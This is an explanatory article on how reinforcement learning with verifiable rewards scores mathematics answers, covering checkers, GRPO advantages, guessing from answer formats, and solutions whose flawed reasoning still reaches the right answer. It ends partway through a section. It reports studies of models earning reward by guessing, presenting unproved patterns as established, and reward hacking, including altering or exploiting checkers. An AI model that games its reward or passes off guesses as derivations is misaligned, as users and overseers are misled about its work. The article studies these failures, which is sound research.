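# Correct mathematics answers without sound mathematics: guessing, invalid reasoning and exploited checkers

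## How does a mathematics answer earn its reward, and what goes unchecked?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. The checker may be a short program, a second language model (a judge model) or a formal proof checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most open reasoning models are now trained with RLVR.

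In mathematics the reward is usually an outcome reward, which depends on whether the checker accepts the final answer and not on the working before it. A response with invalid working can therefore earn the full reward, and training then makes that working more likely along with the answer.

### From problem to reward

Take a small problem: find the sum of the real solutions of x² − 6x + 5 = 0. The solutions are 1 and 5, so the reference answer, stored with the problem, is 6. (Current models would hardly ever miss this one. It is small so that the arithmetic of the reward stays visible.)

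For each problem, the model first samples a group of rollouts, which are complete responses made up of reasoning text, or chain of thought, followed by an answer. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ in method and often in result. The prompt normally specifies a fixed place for the final answer, such as inside LaTeX's "boxed" command, so that a program can find it.

*Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a typical rule-based checker for MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. It extracts the last boxed expression in the response or, failing that, whatever follows the words "the final answer is". The checker then strips units and currency signs from both the extracted answer and the reference, and puts fractions and roots into a common form. If the two match, the answer passes. If they don't, and both are real numbers, the checker compares them with a tolerance of one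 millionth. As a last resort, a computer algebra system spends up to five seconds simplifying their difference and accepts the answer if the result is zero. If the reference is 6, a rollout that boxes 6, 6.0 or 12/2 should pass.

The reward depends heavily on how the extractor finds the answer. The procedure in that design never falls back on the last number in the text, because a number in the working may happen to equal the reference. In the problem above, a rollout that ran out of space while recopying "x² − 6x" would have 6 as its last number, and an extractor that used this fallback would mark it correct.

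The training algorithm receives a single number, 1 or 0. Some teams use +1 and −1, and some add a second reward for layout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the comparison of extracted answers "simple but brittle" because it can reject correct solutions in an unexpected format. More important here, the reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) define one indicator that equals 1 when the answer is correct and another that equals 1 when the chain of thought is accurate and complete, but the reward is only the first indicator.

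### From reward to training signal

A reward of 1 means little until the algorithm knows how the other attempts did. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes that comparison within the group of rollouts for one problem. Each rollout gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of the text in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. The full formula also limits how much the model can change in one update.

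Suppose the model samples eight rollouts for the quadratic. Two factor it correctly as (x − 1)(x − 5) and add 1 and 5. One factors it incorrectly as (x − 2)(x − 4), which expands to x² − 6x + 8, and adds 2 and 4. All three box 6, and the other five box something else.

The rewards are three 1s and five 0s. Their mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and their standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.48. Each of the three accepted rollouts gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about +1.29 using the unrounded deviation, and each of the five others gets about −0.77. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it gives +1.21 and −0.72. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because the formula removes any shift or change of scale.

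So the rollout with the false factorisation gets the same advantage, +1.29, as the two sound ones. The outcome version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the advantage of its whole response, so the tokens that spell out (x − 2)(x − 4) are reinforced as much as those that spell out (x − 1)(x − 5). If the reward had required valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, the flawed rollout would have received about −0.58 and the sound ones about +1.73.

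A rollout's advantage also depends on how the others in its group score. If the flawed rollout had been the only one of eight to reach 6, its advantage would have been about +2.65, twice as large. An unsound solution therefore gets its strongest reinforcement on problems the model can rarely solve. When all eight rollouts reach 6, the rewards are identical and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group and a false factorisation in it goes uncorrected.

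### Correct answers and valid reasoning

The answer can be correct or incorrect and the reasoning sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. The rewards in the table assume the checker makes no mistakes.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | Factors as (x − 1)(x − 5), adds 1 and 5, boxes 6 | 1 |
| Right | Invalid | Factors as (x − 2)(x − 4), adds 2 and 4, boxes 6 | 1 |
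| Wrong | Valid | Finds the solutions 1 and 5, then boxes 5, the larger one | 0 |
| Wrong | Invalid | Factors as (x + 1)(x + 5), adds −1 and −5, boxes −6 | 0 |

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a flawed positive as a response with a right answer and at least one logically invalid step. Its judge model found such steps in 20–40% of the rollouts with correct answers from three models.

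Rewarding only the final answer also penalizes good working that ends in a wrong answer. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) looked for such cases by taking rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter models, keeping the first 90% of each chain of thought, and having the model rewrite the ending. A substantial share of the rollouts that had originally failed turned out to be on a path to the right answer, so training had been discouraging a good deal of sound reasoning. Some that had originally succeeded, particularly short ones, now failed. The experiment measures how reliably a line of reasoning leads to the answer and doesn't check each step, but it suggests that the correctness of the final answer is a noisy measure of the reasoning before it.

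A real checker also makes errors. It can reward a wrong answer (a false accept) or fail to reward a correct one (a false reject). *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) gives ordinary examples of both. One widely used checker rejected a correct expression because it was followed by a full stop. Another accepted 10,001 where the reference was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. Gupta and Joshi also point to sources of error outside the comparison of the two answers, including wrong reference answers, faulty answer extraction and models with enough access to alter the checker.

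The phrase "false positive" has two meanings in this literature. Xin uses it for a wrong answer that passes, while Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use it for a correct answer with unsound reasoning. Both usages are defensible, since, as Gupta and Joshi observe, what counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted the reward to measure. But the two faults need different repairs. A stricter comparison of answers can remove a false accept, but not a flawed positive, because its answer is correct.

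In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. They show that what a developer can observe during RLVR is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts, so their correction relies on outside audits of correctness. The case for looking beyond the reward seems at least as strong for flawed positives, which do not change the accuracy figure.

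The same distinction runs through the way researchers measure a trained model. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses has the correct final answer. If a model produces n responses and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k responses out of n. Verified pass@k uses the same formula but counts only the correct responses whose reasoning is also valid. For the eight rollouts above, pass@1 is 3/8, or 0.375, and verified pass@1 is 2/8, or 0.25. With four attempts the figures are about 0.93 and 0.79. Wen and colleagues call the stricter measure CoT-Pass@K, and Mang and colleagues call it Verified Pass@N. Both groups had far too many solutions to read by hand and let a judge model decide which reasoning was valid, after comparing some of its verdicts with human ones. A verified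 score is therefore only as good as the judge behind it.

### A valid argument may not be the one the model used

Even a perfect check of every step would not show whether the model found its answer by the argument it wrote. Researchers call reasoning text unfaithful when it does not reflect how the model found the answer. Faithfulness is separate from whether the answer is right and whether the written argument is valid, and the quadratic shows that a solution can have some of these three properties without the others.

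Suppose a model finds the solutions 1 and 5 by the method it writes down, then boxes 5 because it overlooked the word "sum". Its argument is sound as far as it goes and accurately records what it did, but the answer is wrong. Now suppose it really does factor the equation as (x − 2)(x − 4) and add 2 and 4. The answer is right and the text still records what happened, but the argument is invalid. Finally, suppose the model has memorised the answer 6 from this exact problem, and writes out the correct factorisation because solutions normally contain one. Every line is true and the answer follows from the lines, but they had no part in producing it.

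A grader that sees only the text could catch the first two failures but not the last, because the text would be the same if the model had used the factorisation. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from experiments that change the reasoning or the question and see how the answer responds, or from the model's internal computation. That computation is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes, and that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

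When a proof is valid, unfaithfulness matters little to someone who wanted a proof, because they can check and use the argument whatever its origin. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model will solve the next problem, since a remembered answer of 6 won't help when the equation changes. Invalid reasoning is useless as a proof, but if it is faithful, it at least shows where the model went wrong.

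Some evaluations deliberately check the final answer and the reasoning separately. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) uses one grader to compare answers with the key and a separate audit to check the reasoning without the key. The grader marks a wrong final answer as wrong even if the response contains a correct argument elsewhere. This separation is sensible, but neither check measures faithfulness.

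### Why developers reward the final answer

There were good reasons to reward the answer alone. Gupta and Joshi note that the reward takes little compute, that it needs no human annotation, and that people widely assumed it would be hard to game.

The scale of training strongly supports the first two. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to about 5.3 million responses. Each could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run, and twice that at the end. That is too much for any team of mathematicians to mark, but a program that compares two short expressions can do it.

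For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's developers decided against training a neural network to score the reasoning. They had seen models exploit such scorers through reward hacking, raising their scores without getting better at the task, and retraining the scorer would have taken more computation. They also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They therefore rewarded correct answers and added a format reward of equal weight for placing the reasoning between set tags. During training with these rewards, the average accuracy of single attempts on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

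There is also an argument that rewarding correct answers should promote sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that, for large groups of rollouts, if valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, GRPO gives valid reasoning a positive advantage on average and invalid reasoning a negative one. The assumption is plausible for most problems, though they acknowledge that it can fail. Even where it holds, the result concerns averages, so the particular rollout that wrote (x − 2)(x − 4) still receives its advantage of +1.29.

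A model can earn that reward without sound mathematics in several ways. The form of a question may leave so few possible answers that a guess succeeds. Errors in the working may cancel out or not affect the quantity the question asks for. The model may recall the answer and write working around it, sometimes with a sudden, unsupported jump to the correct result, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step. Formatting and length can raise the reward without changing the mathematics. A wrong answer may also pass because a program's tolerance is too loose, a judge model approves an empty response, or a formal proof checker correctly certifies a statement that doesn't express the original problem.

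## When can the answer be guessed from the form of the question?

A model that guesses earns the reward whenever its guess matches the reference answer. How often that happens depends largely on how many answers the question leaves open. If each guess has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k independent guesses is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table gives this chance for one guess, for a group of eight rollouts, and for the 1,024 samples per problem that some studies draw. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess has one chance in a thousand of being correct.

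| What the guesser chooses from | 1 guess | 8 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| Four choices | 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 20 remaining candidates | 5% | 34% | nearly 100% |
| All 1,000 AIME answers | 0.1% | 0.8% | 64% |

If a model guesses on a true/false question, about four of eight rollouts are right, and GRPO gives each of those an advantage of +1, whatever reasoning it contains. With 20 candidate answers, exactly one of the eight guesses is right in about 28% of groups, and that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65.

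An outcome reward also makes guessing better than giving up. Admitting failure always earns 0, while guessing among 20 candidates earns 0.05 on average. A derivation the model can complete earns more than either, so the incentive to guess is strongest on problems the model can't solve.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every problem, so it overestimates how often repeated guessing succeeds when p varies. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average p is still 5%, but at least one of eight attempts is correct on only 28% of problems instead of 34%.

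At k = 1,024, even the AIME format does little to prevent correct guesses. Uniform guessing would be expected to score 64%, or about 19 problems in a set of 30. Mang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with an outcome reward, on the 2024 AIME. Its verified pass@1,024 was 26.7%, and its ordinary pass@1,024 was 31.2 points higher, at about 58%, which is still below the score expected from uniform guessing. The model did worse because it was not guessing at random and its wrong answers cluster, but its 58% is poor evidence that it can solve 58% of the problems.

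Smaller values of k raise the same doubt when the answers are easier to narrow down. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) drew 64 responses per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model on the hard part of OlymMATH, their olympiad-level benchmark. At least one response was right on 74% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 22%. They attribute this gap to inconsistency in a model that can solve the problems. Lucky guesses could also produce some of it, and answer scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

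*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the AIME, so guessing can add little to the strongest models' scores there. Guessing matters more for smaller models and harder problems.

### Narrowing the candidates

A guesser can usually rule out some of the answers that the format allows. One example is the problem "How many ordered pairs (a, b) of different positive integers satisfy 1/a + 1/b = 1/12?"

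Swapping a and b turns one solution into another, so the number of solutions is even. The smaller number must be more than 12, or its fraction alone would reach 1/12, and less than 24, or the two fractions would add up to less than 1/12. That leaves eleven values, 13 to 23, each of which determines the other number. At least one works (13 goes with 156), so the answer is an even number from 2 to 22.

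A few lines of easy, valid reasoning have cut the candidates from 1,000 to eleven, including the correct answer, 14. Eight independent random guesses among the eleven would include it 53% of the time.

Questions about largest and smallest values invite a guess from symmetry. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give an example that asks for the largest constant C that the following sum never falls below, for any real a, b and c:

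√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²)

Rotating the three variables leaves the sum unchanged, so a solver may try a = b = c. Under that assumption the sum is smallest when all three equal 1/2, which gives the correct answer, 3√2/2. Since the sum takes that value at one point, C can't be larger than 3√2/2. But the calculation doesn't rule out a smaller sum where the variables differ. The published solution rules this out using Minkowski's inequality, a general theorem about sums of lengths.

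A guess based on symmetry can also give the minimum when the question asks for the maximum. If x, y and z are non-negative and add up to 6, setting each to 2 gives x² + y² + z² = 12, which is the minimum. The maximum is 36, with one variable at 6 and the others at 0.

A model can also narrow the possible answers by favouring familiar constants. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a model that listed the first terms of a sequence as 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The model suspected that the nth term was the whole-number part of n times some constant, and the tenth term, 16, suggested a constant near 1.6. It settled on the golden ratio, about 1.618. Every constant from 1.6 up to (but not including) 5/3 fits those seven terms equally well, so the only reason to prefer the golden ratio was that it appears in so many problems.

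Some of this narrowing happens even without written working. When Mang and colleagues made a model answer AIME problems directly, most of the candidates they list for a problem whose answer is 540 were multiples of 12. Several were above 999, the largest answer AIME allows, so the model wasn't fully using the answer format.

### Extrapolating from small cases

Another way to guess is to compute the first few cases and continue the pattern. Suppose the question is how many strings of ten 0s and 1s have no two 1s next to each other. Direct counting gives 2 strings of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four. The 5 and the 8 are each the sum of the previous two numbers. Continuing the pattern gives 13, 21, 34, 55, 89 and, for length ten, 144, which is correct.

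The missing proof is short. In a valid string that ends in 0, any valid string one digit shorter can come before the 0. A valid string of length two or more that ends in 1 must end in 01, and any valid string two digits shorter can come before the 01. So each count is the sum of the two before it.

Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its inside into regions. If no three lines cross at the same spot, one, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The count doubles with each added point up to five, but eight points give 99 regions, not the 128 that continued doubling would give.

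The doubling up to five points is a coincidence and stops at six points, which give 31 regions rather than 32. The number of regions is 1, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings. Each pair of points adds a line and each set of four points adds a crossing, so eight points give 1 + 28 + 70 = 99 regions.

Five cases supported the false pattern and only four supported the true one, so a solver can't tell them apart by counting the cases that fit. Under an outcome reward, extrapolating scores 1 in the string problem and 0 in the circle problem. If patterns in the training problems usually hold, as seems likely for contest problems with tidy answers, habitual extrapolation gets a high reward on average.

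### Evidence from trained models

Sheng and colleagues built their benchmark, IneqMath, to separate finding an answer from proving it. They turned inequality proofs into questions with short answers. Some, like the one above, ask for the best constant. Others ask which of six options gives the relation between two expressions, so a random guess is right 16.7% of the time.

Two substitutions can improve those odds considerably. One of their examples takes positive a, b and c with abc = 1 and compares (b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c with √a + √b + √c + 3. Setting all three variables to 1 makes both sides 6, which rules out the two strict inequalities. Setting a = 4 and b = c = 1/2 makes the left side about 13.2 and the right side about 6.4, which rules out "equal" and "at most". Only "at least" and "none of the above" remain. "At least" is correct, but the solver has not proved that it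 holds for any other values of a, b and c.

The test set has 200 new problems written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 29 models tested were asked for rigorous steps. One judge model checked the final answers, and four others checked the reasoning for generalisation from toy cases, logical gaps, careless approximation and arithmetic errors. A solution had to pass all five checks to count as correct overall.

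Grok 3 mini scored 71.5% on answers alone but 6.0% overall, and OpenAI's o1 scored 62.5% and 8.0%. Guessing doesn't explain all of the difference. On average, 85.0% of responses had a logical gap and 59.7% generalised from toy cases. Both averages include responses with wrong answers, so neither is the share of correct answers that models guessed. The toy-case judge was fairly reliable on solutions that people had labelled. Of its flags, 86% were right, and it caught 97% of the real cases.

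Later models do this much less, though not uniformly. On the official IneqMath leaderboard, whose newest entries date from August 2025, GPT-5 scored 66.5% on answers and 47.0% overall, and 4.5% of its responses generalised from toy cases. Grok 4 would rank above it on answers alone, at 76.0%, but scored only 8.0% overall, and 43% of its responses generalised from toy cases.

Sun and colleagues also saw guessing in their data. In one optimisation problem, o3-mini assumed by symmetry that two sides were equal and never showed that this gave the optimum. In another, a model assumed symmetry and answered 3081 when the correct answer was 2625. They found similar behaviour on the AIME but did not measure how common it was.

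In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen professional mathematicians to review 29 raw reasoning traces from o3-mini-high on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that their institute, Epoch AI, commissioned. Thirteen traces reached the correct answer. In a "substantial minority" of those, the model had essentially guessed without completing the intended reasoning, which Ho and colleagues call "cheesing". In one case it got the answer by using a correct conjecture that it didn't try to prove. More often than not, however, it solved the problem without cheesing. Thirteen solutions are too few for a reliable rate, and OpenAI supplied the traces.

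In the largest recent measurement, Ren and colleagues audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and added a set of easy problems for comparison. A panel of judge models flagged solutions that replaced the essential derivation with a shortcut, such as a guessed formula, an extrapolated pattern or a numerical search. In mathematics, the panel flagged 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% of solutions to competition problems and 41.3% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Across mathematics, physics and chemistry, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest flagged share of correct answers, at 8.2%. The highest, 44.1%, belonged to GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. The share for GPT-5.5 was 21.0%.

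These figures include some shortcuts that are not guesses. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes from their product. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer correct, whatever method the problem was supposed to test. Still, guessed formulas, guessed answers and extrapolated patterns made up 77% of the flagged mathematics solutions, although the judges were much better at noticing a shortcut than at identifying its type.

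The panel agreed with expert labels on about 80% of mathematics solutions. Across all three subjects, it missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds. This may be wrong for models that seldom take shortcuts, because false flags could outnumber misses.

Their results also suggest that the accuracy of a guess depends on the model. Only 7% of GPT-4.1's flagged solutions had the right answer. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, flagged solutions were at least as likely to be right as unflagged ones. More capable models are probably better at picking out reliable patterns.

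Ren and colleagues then tested whether the models could have derived the answers they had guessed. In their strictest prompt, they told three of the models to plan the derivation, mark any guessed step and decline if they couldn't solve the problem rigorously. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, and the models declined 27.7% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged barely changed, from 41.8% to 40.6%. Most of the correct answers lost under this prompt had come from shortcuts, and the models did not derive them when told not to guess.

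### Keeping guessable problems out

Developers can try to remove guessable problems before training. For Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI dropped multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, and problems that a model could answer in a few tries without reasoning. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) credits Kimi for a similar filter, which removes a problem if small models answer it correctly without thinking in any of eight tries.

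Dropping formats such as multiple choice removes the questions that are easiest to guess, but an open question can have nearly as few plausible answers. For example, the answer to "Find the smallest n such that..." is often a small whole number. Leaving out proofs because a program can't mark them also removes the questions where guessing helps least.

Eight attempts by one model will catch a true/false question 99.6% of the time, but will miss a problem with a 1-in-20 chance of being guessed about 66% of the time. The filter also misses guesses that require some working first. A model that must answer immediately can't count the strings of length one to four, so the string problem could pass the filter, and training on it could then reward extrapolation. The filter can also wrongly remove problems, since a correct immediate answer may only mean that the problem was easy or that the model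 remembered it.

Big-Math, a collection of training problems, includes multiple-choice questions rewritten as open-ended ones. The rewriting keeps the mathematics and removes the one-in-four chance of picking the right option at random, but a model may still guess a simple answer such as 2 or 1/2.

DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, converted answers to integers, which are easy for a program to compare. This can also make the answers easier to guess. Suppose the original answer is (3 + √5)/2, and the new question says the answer has the form (a + √b)/c and asks for a + b + c. The reference answer becomes 10, which is much easier to guess than the original expression. The wrong answer (5 + √3)/2 would also give 10.

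OlymMATH uses a similar device, but to test whether a model has found every solution. When a problem has several solutions, it asks for their sum or the sum of their squares. For x² − 6x + 5 = 0, a model that finds only the solution 5 would fail. A plain sum would still accept the false solutions 2 and 4, which also add up to 6. The sum of squares would reject them, because they give 20 instead of 26.

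FrontierMath asked its problem writers for answers that are hard to guess, a requirement that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "guessproofness". Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still reach an answer through a conjecture it never proved, because the answers are numbers or symbolic expressions.

A large answer is hard to guess blindly, but a model can still reach it by guessing a formula that looks convincing after a few small checks. One problem in the audit by Ren and colleagues asked for the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model asserted that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519 to get 537,686.

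### When a guess is good mathematics

Mathematicians often have to guess. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) repeats the maxim that you have to guess a theorem before you prove it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes how unsound rules can produce good conjectures, such as going from "A implies B" to "B implies A" or generalising from a varied set of examples. The results aren't guaranteed to be true, but they are much more likely to be true than random statements. Trying small cases also makes a model a better mathematician, and one of Epoch's reviewers credited o3-mini-high with a "mathematician-like sense of curiosity" for its quick experiments.

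So guessing itself can't be the fault. Ren and colleagues judge a step by its role in the solution, asking whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that the answer is compatible with what the solver checked. In the problem about 1/a + 1/b = 1/12, after the same initial narrowing, picking 14 from the eleven even numbers is a guess, while testing every value from 13 to 23, finding that seven work and doubling that number is a complete proof.

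A guess becomes a flaw when the solution treats it as established. A solution that counts the short strings and reports 144 as a conjecture contains no error, and writing down 144 is good tactics on a contest that marks only answers. The step is invalid if the solution concludes from those counts that the pattern holds for every length. An outcome reward gives both solutions the same score, and adding the short proof that justifies the pattern would not raise it.

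## How can reasoning that contains errors end at the right answer?

A model can also earn the reward with a full derivation that contains mistakes. Two mistakes may cancel, or a mistake may change something that the final answer doesn't depend on.

### Errors that cancel

Reasoning that contains errors can reach the right answer when the errors cancel. Suppose a model is asked how many multiples of 7 there are from 1 to 100. Dividing 100 by 7 gives about 14.3, so the correct answer is 14. The model wrongly rounds up to 15, even though the fifteenth multiple is 105. It then subtracts 1 "to exclude zero", which is also an error because the division never counted zero, and gives 14 as its final answer.

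If 100 is replaced with 98, the same steps give the wrong answer. Dividing by 7 gives exactly 14, rounding up changes nothing, and subtracting 1 gives 13. The right answer is still 14, since 98 is itself a multiple of 7. The method counts only the multiples below the limit, so it misses 98.

Changing the numbers and rerunning the method is an easy test for answers that are right by accident, but it can miss them. Among the limits from 1 to 100, this faulty method fails only on the 14 multiples of 7, so a limit picked at random would expose it about one time in seven. The test can also wrongly reject a sound argument. If the model had written that 100 is not a multiple of 7, so that rounding up and subtracting 1 is the same as rounding down, its solution would have been valid even though the method fails at 98. The test also can't detect a missing proof, because the pattern in the string problem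 gives the right count for every length, whether or not anyone has proved it.

When two errors cancel, an outcome reward makes them hard to remove one at a time. A rollout that rounds correctly but still subtracts 1 gets 13, and one that rounds up but subtracts nothing gets 15. Both score 0 despite having one error instead of two, so training would favour the solution with both errors over either of these.

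Counting questions are especially open to this, because a count doesn't show which items went into it. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), which deals with AI agents that count events in logs, states the general rule:

error in the count = number of extra items − number of missed items

A model asked how many primes are below 20 might list 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The list includes 1, which isn't prime, and omits 2, but these errors cancel, so the count of 8 is correct. The same list would give the wrong sum, 76 instead of 77.

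Errors can also cancel in the work of strong models. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 hard physics questions, and looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions. In one solution, the model put the same unwanted factor into both parts of the calculation. The factor was a Jacobi symbol, which here could only be 1 or −1, so the two copies multiplied to 1 and the final expression was correct. Changing the numbers would not expose this error, because the factor cancels whichever value it has.

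### Six types of flawed positive

Mang and colleagues sorted flawed solutions by hand. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 9,000 problems with an outcome reward. They then collected four responses to each of 170 questions: 30 from the AIME, 40 from the AMC (an easier American contest), 50 from MATH500 and 50 from OlympiadBench.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the responses and drafted a list of error types. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics then identified the flawed positives and gave each a type from the list or added a new one. They could use a search engine and language models. They discarded five problems, most of them because they couldn't judge the solutions with confidence. The final list has six types. The examples in the table are from Mang and colleagues.

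| Type | Count | Example | Why the answer is still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | The solution is x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s | 16/64 does equal 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | It always is |
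| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, then writes x = 73 | 73 is correct, though nothing supports it |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral to find its largest area | The largest such triangle is equilateral |
| Errors irrelevant to the outcome | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 | The question asks for the absolute value of x |

The counts add up to 131, but one response can show several types, so there may be fewer than 131 flawed responses. The counts come from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and the difference between 22 and 18 means little.

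The most common type of error can be mild. If a question asks for the positive solution of x² = 2x, dividing both sides by x gives the correct answer, 2. If the question asked for all solutions, the same step would miss 0.

Numerical coincidences are worse, because the method has no connection with the right one. Crossing out the 6s turns 36/64 into 3/4, when it should be 9/16. In another example, a model calculated a probability of 9/20 when the correct value was 7/22. The required answer was the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 for both fractions. Fourteen fractions in lowest terms between 0 and 1 give that sum.

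Mang and colleagues have no separate type for cancelling errors. In the instructions for their judge model, they put "double errors canceling out" under errors irrelevant to the outcome. If the annotators did the same, cancellation accounts for at most 15 of the 131 labels. But the types are not clearly separated, since the same instructions also mention sums of the form m + n under numerical coincidence.

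Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, observe that other errors may offset a calculation error, but they put all calculation errors in one category, whether offset or not. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step. In eight, the false step was part of an exploration or the model repaired it. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a numerical or algebraic error that left the requested result intact, including the Jacobi symbol that squared to 1. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two. None of the three studies reports how often errors cancel, so the rate is unknown.

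Larger models make several of the same kinds of error. In one problem, Mang and colleagues asked leading models how many pairs of positive real numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. There is one such pair. Claude 4 Sonnet found it by trial, tried some alternatives without success, and claimed that there were no others. GPT-5 ignored a possible zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made a mistake when substituting variables.

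A complete solution is short. The three brackets are at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), respectively, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. These bounds multiply to 32ab, so each bracket must equal its bound, which happens only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

### One solution with three of the flaws

A single response from the small model shows how these errors combine. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, such that for every n

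f(n+1) + 1 − g(n+1) = g^(f(n))(n) + f^(g(n)+1)(n)

Here, a superscript gives the number of times to apply the function, so f²(n) means f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

The model first tests f(n) = n with g(n) = n, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n. Both pairs fail at n = 1. Under the heading of a different approach, it then substitutes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, with no indication of where this pair came from. This unexplained substitution is the miracle step. Both sides equal 2 at n = 1, and the model presents the pair as a solution after testing only that value, which is inductive overgeneralisation.

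To show that there is no other solution, the model assumes that g(n) = 1 for all n, which reduces the equation to f²(n) + 1 = f(n + 1). It then substitutes f(n) = n but reads f²(n) as n squared rather than f(f(n)), which gives n² + 1 = n + 1. It finds that this is not true for all n and concludes that f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 is the only solution. Mang and colleagues classify the misreading as irrelevant to the outcome.

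That seems generous, because the model's last equation, as written, disproves the answer it then boxes. The correct value of f(f(n)) is n, which turns the equation into n + 1 = n + 1. That holds for every n, so the correct calculation would have supplied the general check that the model skipped earlier. The argument that there is no other solution covers only the constant function g(n) = 1, so the harder half of the problem is missing. The boxed answer still matches the reference, so the reward is 1.

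### What the final answer leaves out

A wrong intermediate value can still lead to the right answer if the answer depends on only part of the information in that value. Suppose the correct working gives a value x, the model's working gives a different value x′, and the final answer is some function h of that value. The model's answer is right whenever h(x′) = h(x). The more values h maps to the same answer, the more errors can leave the answer unchanged.

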